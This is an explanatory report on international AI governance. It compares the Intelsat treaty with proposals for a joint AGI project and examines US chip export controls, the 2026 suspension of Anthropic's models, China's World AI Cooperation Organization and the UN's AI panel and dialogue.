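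Shares could now also change without a new treaty. The organisation recalculated them every March based on each member's actual use of the satellites, so the American share fell as other countries made more calls. By the early 1980s Comsat held roughly a quarter.

Each state had one vote in the Assembly, but this gave small states limited power. The Assembly could amend the treaty and had to confirm the director general, but on general policy it could mostly only make recommendations. The telecommunications bodies that had invested met separately, also with one vote each, and set general rules on charges and access. The board, where the heaviest users had the most votes, controlled construction, purchasing and budgets. It reserved up to five seats for regional groups of small users, but those seats carried few votes.

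Membership grew under both agreements, from eleven original members (Comsat 1978) to about 80 when the definitive agreements entered into force and more than 140 by 2001.

### Why the United States gave up control

The United States came to the conference because of the 1964 promise, but its partners had bargaining power there because each country that joined the communications network made it more useful to the others. A network of n countries has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairwise connections, or 45 for ten countries and 190 for twenty. In 1965, Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, provided a single pathway between the United States and Europe. By 1973, more than 260 pathways linked ground stations in 49 countries (Comsat 1973). If members had left, the United States would have lost connections as well as contributions to the cost.

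Members could also threaten to build regional systems. American officials feared that these would weaken Intelsat and help the Soviet Union attract countries to a system of its own. The United States had a strong counter-threat, because no ally could yet launch a large satellite without American help. From 1965 its policy was not to launch communications satellites that competed with Intelsat. In 1974 it launched a communications satellite for France and West Germany, but only on condition that they used it for experiments.

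The United States also had less to lose by giving up control than it had in 1964. Intelsat had reached global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing, so the government had already won much of the prestige it wanted. It had also got its choice of satellite. The treaty did not apply to satellites built solely for national security, so the American military could keep separate systems under its own command.

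The 1973 terms therefore meet the test of restraint better than the test of free acceptance. They limited the United States' power over a commercial network it had built, but its control over launches still restricted what its partners could do outside that network.

### What Intelsat did not achieve

The Soviet Union did not join the founding group because it had little to gain. Most of its long-distance traffic was domestic, and votes based on international calls would have given it little influence. It proposed a rival system, Intersputnik, in 1968 and founded it with eight allies in 1971. Each member had one vote, but Intersputnik stayed small. Intelsat did keep one member across the Cold War divide. A United Nations treaty record shows that the communist government of reunited Vietnam chose in 1978 to retain the country's membership.

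The single global system did not last either. Countries built domestic satellites in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s. In 1984 President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat, and by the 1990s fibre-optic cables were taking much of its telephone traffic. Because Intelsat had to charge all users the same rates, competition in rich countries also lowered prices in poor ones. After the Cold War ended, rich members had less reason to support this arrangement, and in 2001 they privatised the organisation.

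### The proposal to copy Intelsat for AI

MacAskill and Hadshar suggest Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. Earlier writers had used the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, or CERN, the European physics laboratory, as models. In a Forethought podcast, Hadshar argues for treating AGI as commercial infrastructure instead. In their report, MacAskill and Hadshar claim that Intelsat shows such a project is feasible, since a leading state chose to share an important technology and both it and its allies gained. They do not claim that the project would be desirable.

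MacAskill turned the idea into a draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which he describes as a work in progress. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity. The other founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would share 15 per cent. Ten per cent would go to all countries that followed the rules, and later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Members would stop training the most capable models outside the project. New terms would follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

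Votes would be proportional to equity, except that equity bought by companies would carry no votes. The United States could settle most questions alone, but major ones, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Without the requirement for founders' consent, the United States could decide major questions alone too if companies bought all 23 per cent of the equity available to them. States would then hold the other 77 per cent, and the American 52 per cent would carry 67.5 per cent of the votes (52 ÷ 77), just over two-thirds. MacAskill's summary includes the consent requirement, but his draft treaty text omits it. His plan also lacks Intelsat's yearly recalculation of shares, so the American share would not shrink as other countries used the technology more.

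### Whether the model fits a technology that rewards exclusion

A satellite network loses value when a country stays out, but an AI model works just as well if France cannot use it. A state's lead in AI may even be worth more if fewer others share it, because the military and commercial advantage depends on rivals not having the same system. MacAskill's plan reflects this by aiming at a monopoly on AGI development, which he hopes would leave time to slow down and deal with dangers, and by excluding countries that break the rules from trade in AI.

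Some reasons for wide membership remain. Dangerous AI can be contained only if every country able to train it agrees to the project's limits. The United States also needs its allies more than it did in 1964, since the most advanced chips depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. Forethought argues that this gives the allies more bargaining power, and that the gains from AGI could be so large that even a small share would be worth having. But suppliers may lose that power once the United States has enough chips, whereas Intelsat needed foreign ground stations for as long as it operated.

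Sharing AGI would also be harder because a single system could serve both civilian and military purposes, whereas the United States could share a civilian satellite network and keep its military satellites separate. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest limiting full access to a few trusted allies, which would make secrets easier to protect but give up much of the broad membership that made Intelsat valuable. An unsafe rival project outside the group would also be more dangerous than Intersputnik, which mainly took some customers from Intelsat.

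The scheduled renegotiation is the hardest part of Intelsat to copy for AI. Partners accepted weak terms in 1964 because they expected to be stronger by 1969. MacAskill and Hadshar concede that if the American lead in AI grows instead, the United States may be less willing to trade later influence for early control. If renegotiation came as late as five years after AGI, the leader might no longer need anyone else's chips, money or consent. If the first treaty also stayed in force until the parties agreed on a second, as Intelsat's did, the leader could keep its majority by refusing every proposal.

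MacAskill tries to preserve the partners' bargaining power by physical means. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and every founder would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allows, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and two-thirds of them would have to agree to unlock it. These safeguards would have to work before AGI arrived, and the encryption would fail as a safeguard if the United States had even one unencrypted copy.

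## The American plan for AI leadership and its chip controls

The United States gave its Intelsat partners votes, shares and a date for new talks, but its current AI strategy offers other countries technology without any part in decisions about it. The White House set out that strategy in July 2025 in *America's AI Action Plan*, and the Department of Commerce turns part of it into binding rules through its controls on advanced chips. The US government justifies the strategy in terms of national interests and keeps control of it. Whether other countries gain from it depends largely on how they obtain American AI and on what happens when the US government changes its mind.

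### The aim of dominance

On the plan's first page, President Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The three officials who signed the introduction compare the competition over AI to the space race and write that the United States "and its allies" must win. The gains they list, such as well-paid jobs and a higher standard of living, are for Americans.

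The plan has three pillars:

- Innovation: remove rules that slow companies down, support open models, spread AI through the government and the armed forces, and fund research on how to understand and control AI systems.
- Infrastructure: build data centres, chip factories and power supplies faster.
- Diplomacy and security: export American AI, counter Chinese influence in international bodies, tighten chip controls, test frontier models for security risks and guard against engineered diseases.

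The American plan makes recommendations to federal agencies, which need separate rules to bind companies or foreign buyers. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, classifies the plan as applying mainly to the government.

Some of the recommendations address dangers that all states share. The White House wants government experts to test whether frontier models could be used in cyberattacks or in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It also wants every institution that receives federal research money to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and it wants this requirement enforced rather than left to voluntary promises. Screening is a weakest-link problem, since a terrorist whom an American supplier turns away could order from a careless one abroad, so the plan calls for work with allies on international adoption.

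### Exports to allies and work in international bodies

The White House offers American AI to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". The offer covers the "full stack" of chips, models, software, applications and technical standards. The plan's rationale is that if American companies do not meet foreign demand, buyers will turn to rivals and come to depend on them.

Under the export programme, groups of companies propose packages and the Department of Commerce selects among them. Several agencies, including the government's export and development banks, then help arrange deals that meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". Mondaq describes a website, AIexports.gov, that connects American companies with foreign buyers, and diplomats promote the products abroad. However, a selected package has no guarantee of financing or an export licence under a call for proposals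 that opened in April 2026, apparently for this programme (Federal Register, 2026). A foreign government could therefore negotiate over a package that one part of the Commerce Department promotes and still have to wait for another part to permit the sale.

The plan uses the word "alliance", but it creates no council in which members would decide anything together. Where it describes the alliance in detail, the stated purpose is to "induce key allies" to adopt protections and export controls that complement American ones.

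The plan's section on international bodies names the United Nations, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and the International Telecommunication Union, among others. The White House complains that too many of their efforts have favoured "burdensome regulations" or vague codes of conduct, or have been influenced by Chinese companies seeking to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It tells its diplomats to argue within these bodies for approaches that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) points out that the plan stops short of calling for global collaboration on AI safety or security.

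### How chip controls bind other countries

American chip controls still apply after a chip has left the United States. A controlled chip needs a licence for a restricted destination when it is first exported, when its owner resells it to another country, and when one company transfers it to another within the same country. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, the US government also claims authority over goods that foreign factories make with American technology or software.

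The chip controls give one government a say over data centres worldwide, because buyers have few other sources of advanced chips. According to the plan, the United States and its close allies hold "near-monopolies" on many of the components and processes needed to make them.

The controls therefore depend on allies' help. The White House wants allies to follow American controls and not "backfill" by selling what American companies may not. If allies backfill, it openly proposes to use the Foreign Direct Product Rule and tariffs against them. It prefers agreements among small groups of states to "sole reliance on multilateral treaty bodies". An ally that adopts the controls under such pressure has not freely accepted them, even if it also sees some benefit.

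### The diffusion rule of January 2025

The Biden administration had tried a much broader system in its last days. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department announced on 13 January 2025, required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions by tier. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 exempt allies, among them Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Officials were expected to refuse licences for China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo. Dozens of countries in between each received a national cap on computing power, and officials would normally approve sales up to that cap. The rule also required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models.

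Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compared the scheme to the Allied rationing system of the First World War. The scheme's middle tier included India, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Poland, a NATO member whose neighbour Germany had no cap. Companies in a middle-tier country would have competed for the national quota, but one that met American security conditions could have obtained more than six times the computing power otherwise allowed for its whole country. To qualify, it would have had to reassess its business with embargoed states. The rule thus used access to chips to spread American security practice and draw companies away from China.

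In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. That decision left a gap. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, it created an opening for sales to Chinese companies outside China, and about a year passed before the Commerce Department said it would require licences for them wherever they operated. In the meantime the department had relaxed its policy on sales to China itself. With BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials stopped presuming that they would refuse to license chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began to judge each application on its merits. (BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the department that runs export controls.)

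### The data-centre rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could still rent them over the internet from a data centre in another country. On 19 November 2026 BIS published a rule to stop this. According to the bureau's summary, *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, the rule is meant to keep such rentals from undermining existing limits on access to "sensitive American technology". The bureau calls the hardware "super intelligence (SI) chips", the US government's current term for AI chips.

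BIS named three dangers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026): faster development of weapons of mass destruction, sophisticated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and disruption of the global military balance. Other states also have reason to fear the first two. Preventing the third is a national interest of the United States and its allies, since a state that dislikes the present balance would welcome a change.

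One part of the rule requires suppliers anywhere in the world to get a licence for chips if they know that a data centre will give a restricted company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). Restricted companies are those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s, the figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites from TechCrunch. For Nvidia's newer chips, it is about 330, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced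 SI chips*.

Suppose a French operator rents 500 H100s to a Chinese company. That is about 7.9 million TPP, below the threshold. If the operator adds 500 more at a second site and the two sites share the work, BIS counts them together, and the total of 15.8 million requires a licence. The requirement would still apply if the operator used an intermediary, because the rule also covers indirect access. It would also apply if the chips had arrived years earlier. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that installed chips can come under the rule when their use changes. Operators that already serve restricted companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises that if a data centre will not say who its customers are, the supplier must assume the worst about them.

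Under the other part, suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to anyone in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS considers these countries more likely than most to let chips leak to restricted buyers. The Commerce Department can add more countries. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that exports to some 40 countries already needed licences. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals that involve only preapproved organisations.

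Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if they report monthly. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore import chips without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor must apply for one. The exemption has a security rationale, because the US government can supervise and punish its own companies more easily, but it also gives them a commercial advantage.

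The November rule formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule. The two compare as follows:

| | Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Data-centre rule, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Never enforced | In effect, with public comments due by January 2027 |
| Close allies | 18 exempt from licences | No general licence, but the worldwide limit on serving restricted companies applies |
| Other countries | National caps for dozens of them | Licences for five more countries in addition to about 40 |
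| China and other embargoed states | Licences normally refused | Existing limits, extended to rented computing power |
| Weights of advanced closed models | Licence required | No standing control |

### How China and the licensed countries responded

China objected at once. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, quoted by VOA, accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and interfering in China's trade and technology cooperation with other countries. He said that the rule violated understandings between the two governments and that China would take "necessary measures". The governments had been holding talks on AI as the controls tightened. In Washington, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule because it closed loopholes that China had exploited for years.

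News reports from the first days recorded no response from the governments of the five countries newly subject to licensing. The week before the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. That could help Malaysian companies get licences, because BIS will consider how well a country enforces controls and cooperates with American officials. Some of the five countries also belong to the AI organisation that China founded in Shanghai, but their membership does not show what they think of the rule.

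Silence from the five governments would be weak evidence of consent in any case, because they had no vote on the rule and the Commerce Department has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. The department could respond by restricting imports or adding organisations to the Entity List, its trade blacklist.

### The suspension of June 2026

Until 2026, American export controls dealt mainly with chips and the tools that make them. On 12 June that year, the government applied them to two models from the American company Anthropic. Fable 5 was open to the general public. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, had been released to a limited group. The order suspended access by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own employees, according to the statement in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Says US Limits Foreign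 Access To Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called it the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way round the safeguards that kept Fable 5 from finding weaknesses in software. It disabled both models for everyone instead of trying to sort customers by nationality. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that the company objected. It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem, and that this did not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, replied "America First. Always." and said that some things mattered more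 than revenue.

The government lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) described the result as a fragile truce. In *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Sobhan (2026) reported that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

If the jailbreak was as serious as officials feared, stopping it protected hospitals and banks in every country, since they run much the same software. But the order alone would have left American users free to exploit it. Anthropic provided the wider protection by switching the models off for everyone. The order also treated allies and adversaries alike, so a British engineer lost the right to use Fable 5 on the same day and terms as a Russian one.

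### The case that other countries benefit

American leadership could help the rest of the world if the leader is careful. A state that is well ahead can delay a risky model without losing its position, which it may not dare to do with a lead of only a month. Its tests could also warn everyone else because, according to the plan, the risks in American models are likely to preview what others will soon have. The suspension in June showed that officials were willing to interrupt a leading company's sales over a suspected weakness.

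The plan does not commit the United States to using its lead in this way. It instructs companies to innovate "faster and more comprehensively than our competitors", and it does not specify how large a lead would be enough for the country to slow down. Its section on testing frontier models for security risks does not direct agencies to share what they learn with foreign governments. If agencies keep the results to themselves, only the United States will learn about any risks the tests find.

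A stronger argument for the controls is that they slow the spread of dangerous capabilities. Frontier models depend on advanced chips, so the controls limit how many groups can train one, and every country is safer when fewer groups can build a system that designs weapons or escapes human control. Some chips are smuggled past the controls, though nobody knows how many. Chatham House cites a Financial Times report that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced processors reached China in the three months after the Trump administration tightened controls in 2025. Smuggled chips cost more and arrive less reliably than legal ones, so the controls may still delay the spread of dangerous capabilities. The January 2026 decision to consider H200 sales case by case shortens that delay.

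Partners also gain access to technology they could not soon build themselves. Chatham House estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance, while the EU's planned "gigafactories" and France's more ambitious projects might together supply 2 per cent of global computing power once they open in 2027. For most governments, a purely domestic alternative would be slow to build, expensive and worse. The end of the Diffusion Rule also removed the prospect of national chip caps for countries such as Poland and India.

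The plan's support for open models, which anyone can download and modify, offers partners more durable access to AI. Chatham House sees an opportunity for Britain and similar countries to build on these models. An ally that downloads an open model can keep it whatever Washington later decides, but so can a terrorist group. The more the United States helps partners in this way, the less its chip controls can slow the spread of dangerous capability.

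### Dependence on permission

Chatham House argues that the plan treats other countries as customers. Full-stack packages would tie them to American suppliers, much as offices around the world came to depend on Microsoft's software. Switching suppliers becomes harder once a country's hospitals and ministries run on one company's models and chips. The EU, India, Canada and Brazil have committed to reducing their dependence on American and Chinese technology but have taken only small steps.

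American policy since January 2025 gives other countries reason for concern. Within two years, Poland went from capped to uncapped, Brazil went from capped to uncapped and then to licensed, and users of Fable 5 everywhere lost the model for 18 days. Each change came from a decision in Washington, except that American users of Fable 5 lost access because of a company's response to one. None of the changes required the consent of the countries affected. A government planning a ten-year investment in data centres cannot know which rules it will operate them under.

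Buyers have some protection because competition gives the United States a reason to keep its terms attractive. The plan supports exports partly out of fear that buyers will turn to rivals, and Chinese companies offer capable open models that need no contract with an American supplier. Competition helps a large market such as Brazil more than a small country, and it helps least with the most advanced chips, because Chinese suppliers are a weaker alternative there.

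### National security as an argument against domestic rules

The plan also uses the international AI race to justify loosening domestic rules. It presents dominance as a matter of national security, attributes it to fast private innovation, and concludes that the private sector must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape". On that basis, it directs agencies to find and repeal federal rules that hinder AI, to review past consumer-protection cases against companies, and to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when distributing funds. A state legislature that wants safety tests for frontier models may therefore have to weigh them against losing federal money.

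Chatham House argues that the emphasis on speed can only help the technology industry's lobbying against state and federal regulation. This is plausible, but the effect of the race language is hard to separate from that of other motives. The plan also quotes Vice President Vance's argument that onerous rules would favour established companies and paralyse a promising technology, and the administration might have opposed regulation on those economic grounds alone. The race language has also not always been enough to prevent regulation. A 2025 attempt to use a large budget bill to stop states from regulating AI failed, and the plan accepts "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation".

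In June 2026 national security concerns had the opposite effect, when a government order took a model off the market. The order was a poor substitute for a safety rule because it applied to one company, and officials gave that company neither a detailed written case nor a standard it could have met in advance. Two days before the order, Anthropic had itself called for the government to have the power to block models with unacceptable risks, but it complained that the order did not follow the principles of fair, fact-based regulation.

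For other countries, American safety rules matter as much as American export rules. Chip controls can stop a dangerous system from being built in Shanghai or rented in Kuala Lumpur, but they do not limit what a laboratory in California may train. If people lost control of a system there, the consequences would reach even countries that had complied with every licence requirement.

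## China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the UN's AI bodies

Countries that had no vote on the American chip controls can now take part in two sets of institutions for AI. China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, and 29 states, including China, signed its founding agreement in July 2026. The UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, created a scientific panel and a yearly conference on AI in August 2025. Both sets of institutions claim to act for all of humanity, but China is the only leading AI state among WAICO's known members, and the General Assembly appointed the UN panel over American opposition.

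### China's proposals from 2023 to 2025

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road forum in Beijing in October 2023. The initiative called for AI to stay under human control, for developing countries to have a larger voice, and for talks within the UN on an international institution for AI. It also opposed "exclusive groups" and coercive measures that disrupt the AI supply chain. The United States had tightened its chip export controls the day before, so the initiative combined an interest shared by all states with China's own complaint.

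The United States and China still cooperated on AI at the UN in 2024. In March the General Assembly adopted without a vote an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI that China co-sponsored. In July, with American support, it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), issued the same week, called for global cooperation to make AI safe, controllable and fair.

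On 26 July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI, as reported in China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). China released its Action Plan the same day. The translation of Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says AI "can also be an international public good", which states an aim rather than describing AI as it is. The plan covers computing power, data, energy use, technical standards, safety and help for poorer countries. It provides for no inspections, and no penalties for governments or companies that ignore it. The plan also supports the scientific panel and dialogue that UN members were then negotiating.

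Xi's Global Security Initiative of 2022 objects to national framings of security in general, and opposes pursuing one country's security at the expense of others'. Chinese officials use similar reasoning against American chip controls. China has not followed the principle consistently. In October 2025 it announced, on national security grounds, that foreign companies would need its permission to export products containing even small amounts of certain Chinese rare earths, metals used in chip-making and many other industries. The rule closely resembled the American one for foreign goods made with American technology. The following month, China suspended its rule for a year as part of a trade truce with the United States.

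### What the founding agreement contains

Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the WAICO agreement for China on 16 July 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that no country had formally announced before then that it would join. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its stated aim is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction" for all humanity.

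Sun and Zhou (2026), in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, an article for China's state news agency Xinhua, list three areas of work:

- Capacity building, which has priority: training, joint research and technical cooperation, so that developing countries benefit equally from AI.
- Practical cooperation: matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and encouraging shared open-source projects.
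- Support for the UN, including the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement among UN members on digital policy.

The RCC, an association of communications authorities from former Soviet states, lists two more functions for WAICO in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026): harmonising technical standards and ensuring that different countries' systems can work together. Safety is among WAICO's aims, but none of these descriptions mentions testing frontier models or limiting what developers may build.

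The full text of the agreement does not appear to be public. Sun and Zhou write that it covers the organisation's structure, decision procedures and membership, but they do not give the rules. The Standing Committee of China's legislature, the NPC, approved the agreement in a one-sentence decision, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), which does not include the text. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how members will vote, who will pay for the organisation, who will appoint its head, or how many states must ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

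Those terms would show whether China controls the organisation. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which China founded earlier, published its rules. Each member's share of the votes depends mainly on how much capital it subscribes. China has about 26 per cent of the votes, enough to block the most important decisions, which require a three-quarters majority. WAICO might give each state an equal vote, give China a veto or decide everything by consensus. A host country can also gain influence without extra votes, for example by lending staff or paying for the headquarters.

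Sun and Zhou report that WAICO is a platform for exchange and cooperation, and that joining it will not affect a country's cooperation with others or place "unnecessary" constraints on its AI development. Members could later agree on constraints they consider necessary, but no published account of the agreement mentions a duty for any member, including China, to test a model, admit an inspector or stop a training run.

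WAICO has not started work yet. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption, ratifies agreement on establishing World AI* (2026) reported China's ratification on 6 November. Three days later, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said China was the first state to ratify and would keep working to bring the organisation into operation, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

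### Members and absentees

Supercar Blondie, a car and technology site, lists all 29 original signatories in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*, and its totals for Africa and Asia match Stan's. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), a notice from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai.

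| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
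| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

The Foreign Ministry counts 38 founding members, one more than these lists name. None of the 37 belongs to the European Union or the G7, a group of seven rich democracies that includes the United States, Britain, France, Canada and Japan. South Korea, India and Israel are also missing, as are Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which have close ties with both China and the United States. China is the only named member whose companies compete at or near the frontier of AI.

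Many interested governments did not sign. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference that opened the day after the ceremony, so at least some could attend without joining.

The AIIB attracted more of America's allies than WAICO has. Britain, Germany, France, Australia and South Korea became founding members of the bank despite American objections, but none is on the WAICO lists. They may have stayed out for reasons other than WAICO's terms. Relations between China and many of these countries have worsened since 2015, and rich countries have less use for AI training than for a share in a development bank.

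The states that joined were not equally free to refuse. Laos and Pakistan owe China large debts. Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Iran cannot normally obtain licences for advanced American chips, so they have few alternatives to Chinese technology. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia trade heavily with both China and the United States and could more easily have stayed out, as Malaysia's neighbour Thailand seems to have done. Their membership is therefore better evidence than the others' that WAICO offers something governments want. All three were still among the five countries that became subject to American chip licensing in November.

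### Soft power and unmet demand

On one reading, China founded WAICO to gain soft power. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which summarizes a report by the Chinese business magazine Caixin, describes WAICO as part of a push to shape global technology governance outside the UN system.

Xi's offers at the conference fit this reading. He promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. He also promised cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and the use of Mazu, a Chinese AI system that warns of dangerous weather, in 30 countries. If China divided the training places equally among the other 37 founding members, each would get about 27 a year. That many places could help a small ministry a good deal, but they would not let a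 country build frontier AI.

China may gain more from these offers than it gives up. Officials who learn on Chinese systems are more likely to buy them later, and common technical standards favour companies whose products already meet them. China could have made the same offers to each country separately, as it often does with aid, but an organisation in Shanghai also makes it the regular host of AI discussions in which the United States has no seat.

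A second reading is that WAICO meets a real demand. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily, says developing countries are seriously under-represented in AI governance. The newspaper has an obvious interest in this view, but a UN body reached much the same conclusion two years earlier.

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, formed in October 2023, compared seven AI governance initiatives from outside the UN, including principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Bletchley Declaration of the first AI safety summit. Its final report, published in Chinese as *治理人工智能，助力造福人类* (2024), found that 118 of the UN's 193 member states took part in none of the seven. Only Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States took part in all of them. Most of WAICO's known members,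 such as Laos, Zambia and Cuba, were among the 118.

The figure measures exclusion from discussions more than from binding rules, because most of the seven initiatives were declarations or principles. But governments that help draft them learn what others intend and can object early. The 118 countries also had little influence over which dangers the initiatives treated as urgent. For example, a summit on loss of control might not discuss whether a hospital in Lusaka can get an AI model that works in local languages.

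Both readings can be true, since China gains influence partly by offering places to countries the United States and its allies left out. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also said "every nation needs a seat at the table". His support suggests he did not regard WAICO as a rival to the UN, although he had good reason to encourage a major power that promised to respect the UN Charter.

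A member that fell out with its supplier could lose part of what it had received, as could a buyer of American AI exports. It would keep its trained staff, but the weather-warning system might stop working if it relied on Chinese computers or updates. WAICO's published aims include no guarantee that China will never withdraw a service.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The advisory body also recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and UN members agreed to create both in September 2024. Settling the details took almost another year, and the General Assembly adopted them without a vote on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325 (UN General Assembly, *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы*, 2025, in Russian).

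The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, not as government representatives. The Secretary-General received more than 2,600 applications and proposed 40 people for the General Assembly to appoint. At most two members may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. The United States and China each have the maximum of two nationals on the panel. These four make up a tenth of the panel, although a much larger share of the world's leading AI researchers work in those two countries.

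Each year the panel writes a report summarizing existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The report must be relevant to policy without telling governments what to do. The panel could report, for example, that safeguards on current models often fail, but not recommend that governments ban those models. Its mandate also excludes military AI, so it cannot assess the risk of an AI system helping to start an accidental war.

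The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change works under a similar rule against prescribing policy. Its reports gave governments a common account of the science, which helped them negotiate climate treaties, but global emissions kept rising for decades after its first report in 1990. The AI panel may likewise make a danger harder for governments to dispute but not make them act on it. It also has less time, because a yearly report can fall behind a technology that changes within months.

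The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments, companies, researchers and other groups. The resolution scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Governments discuss the panel's report and exchange experience, and two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, summarise the discussion. The Geneva meeting had no power to adopt rules that bind states or companies. At most, the resolution provides for governments to agree on shared priorities in time for a UN review of digital policy in 2027.

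| | WAICO | UN scientific panel | UN Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | China, with 37 other states by November 2026 | UN General Assembly | UN General Assembly |
| Who takes part | Member states | 40 experts, at most two per nationality | All UN members, with companies and other groups |
| Main task | Training, technical cooperation and standards | Yearly report on existing research | Discussion of policy |
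| How it decides | Rules not public | Members write the report themselves | Co-chairs summarise the discussion |
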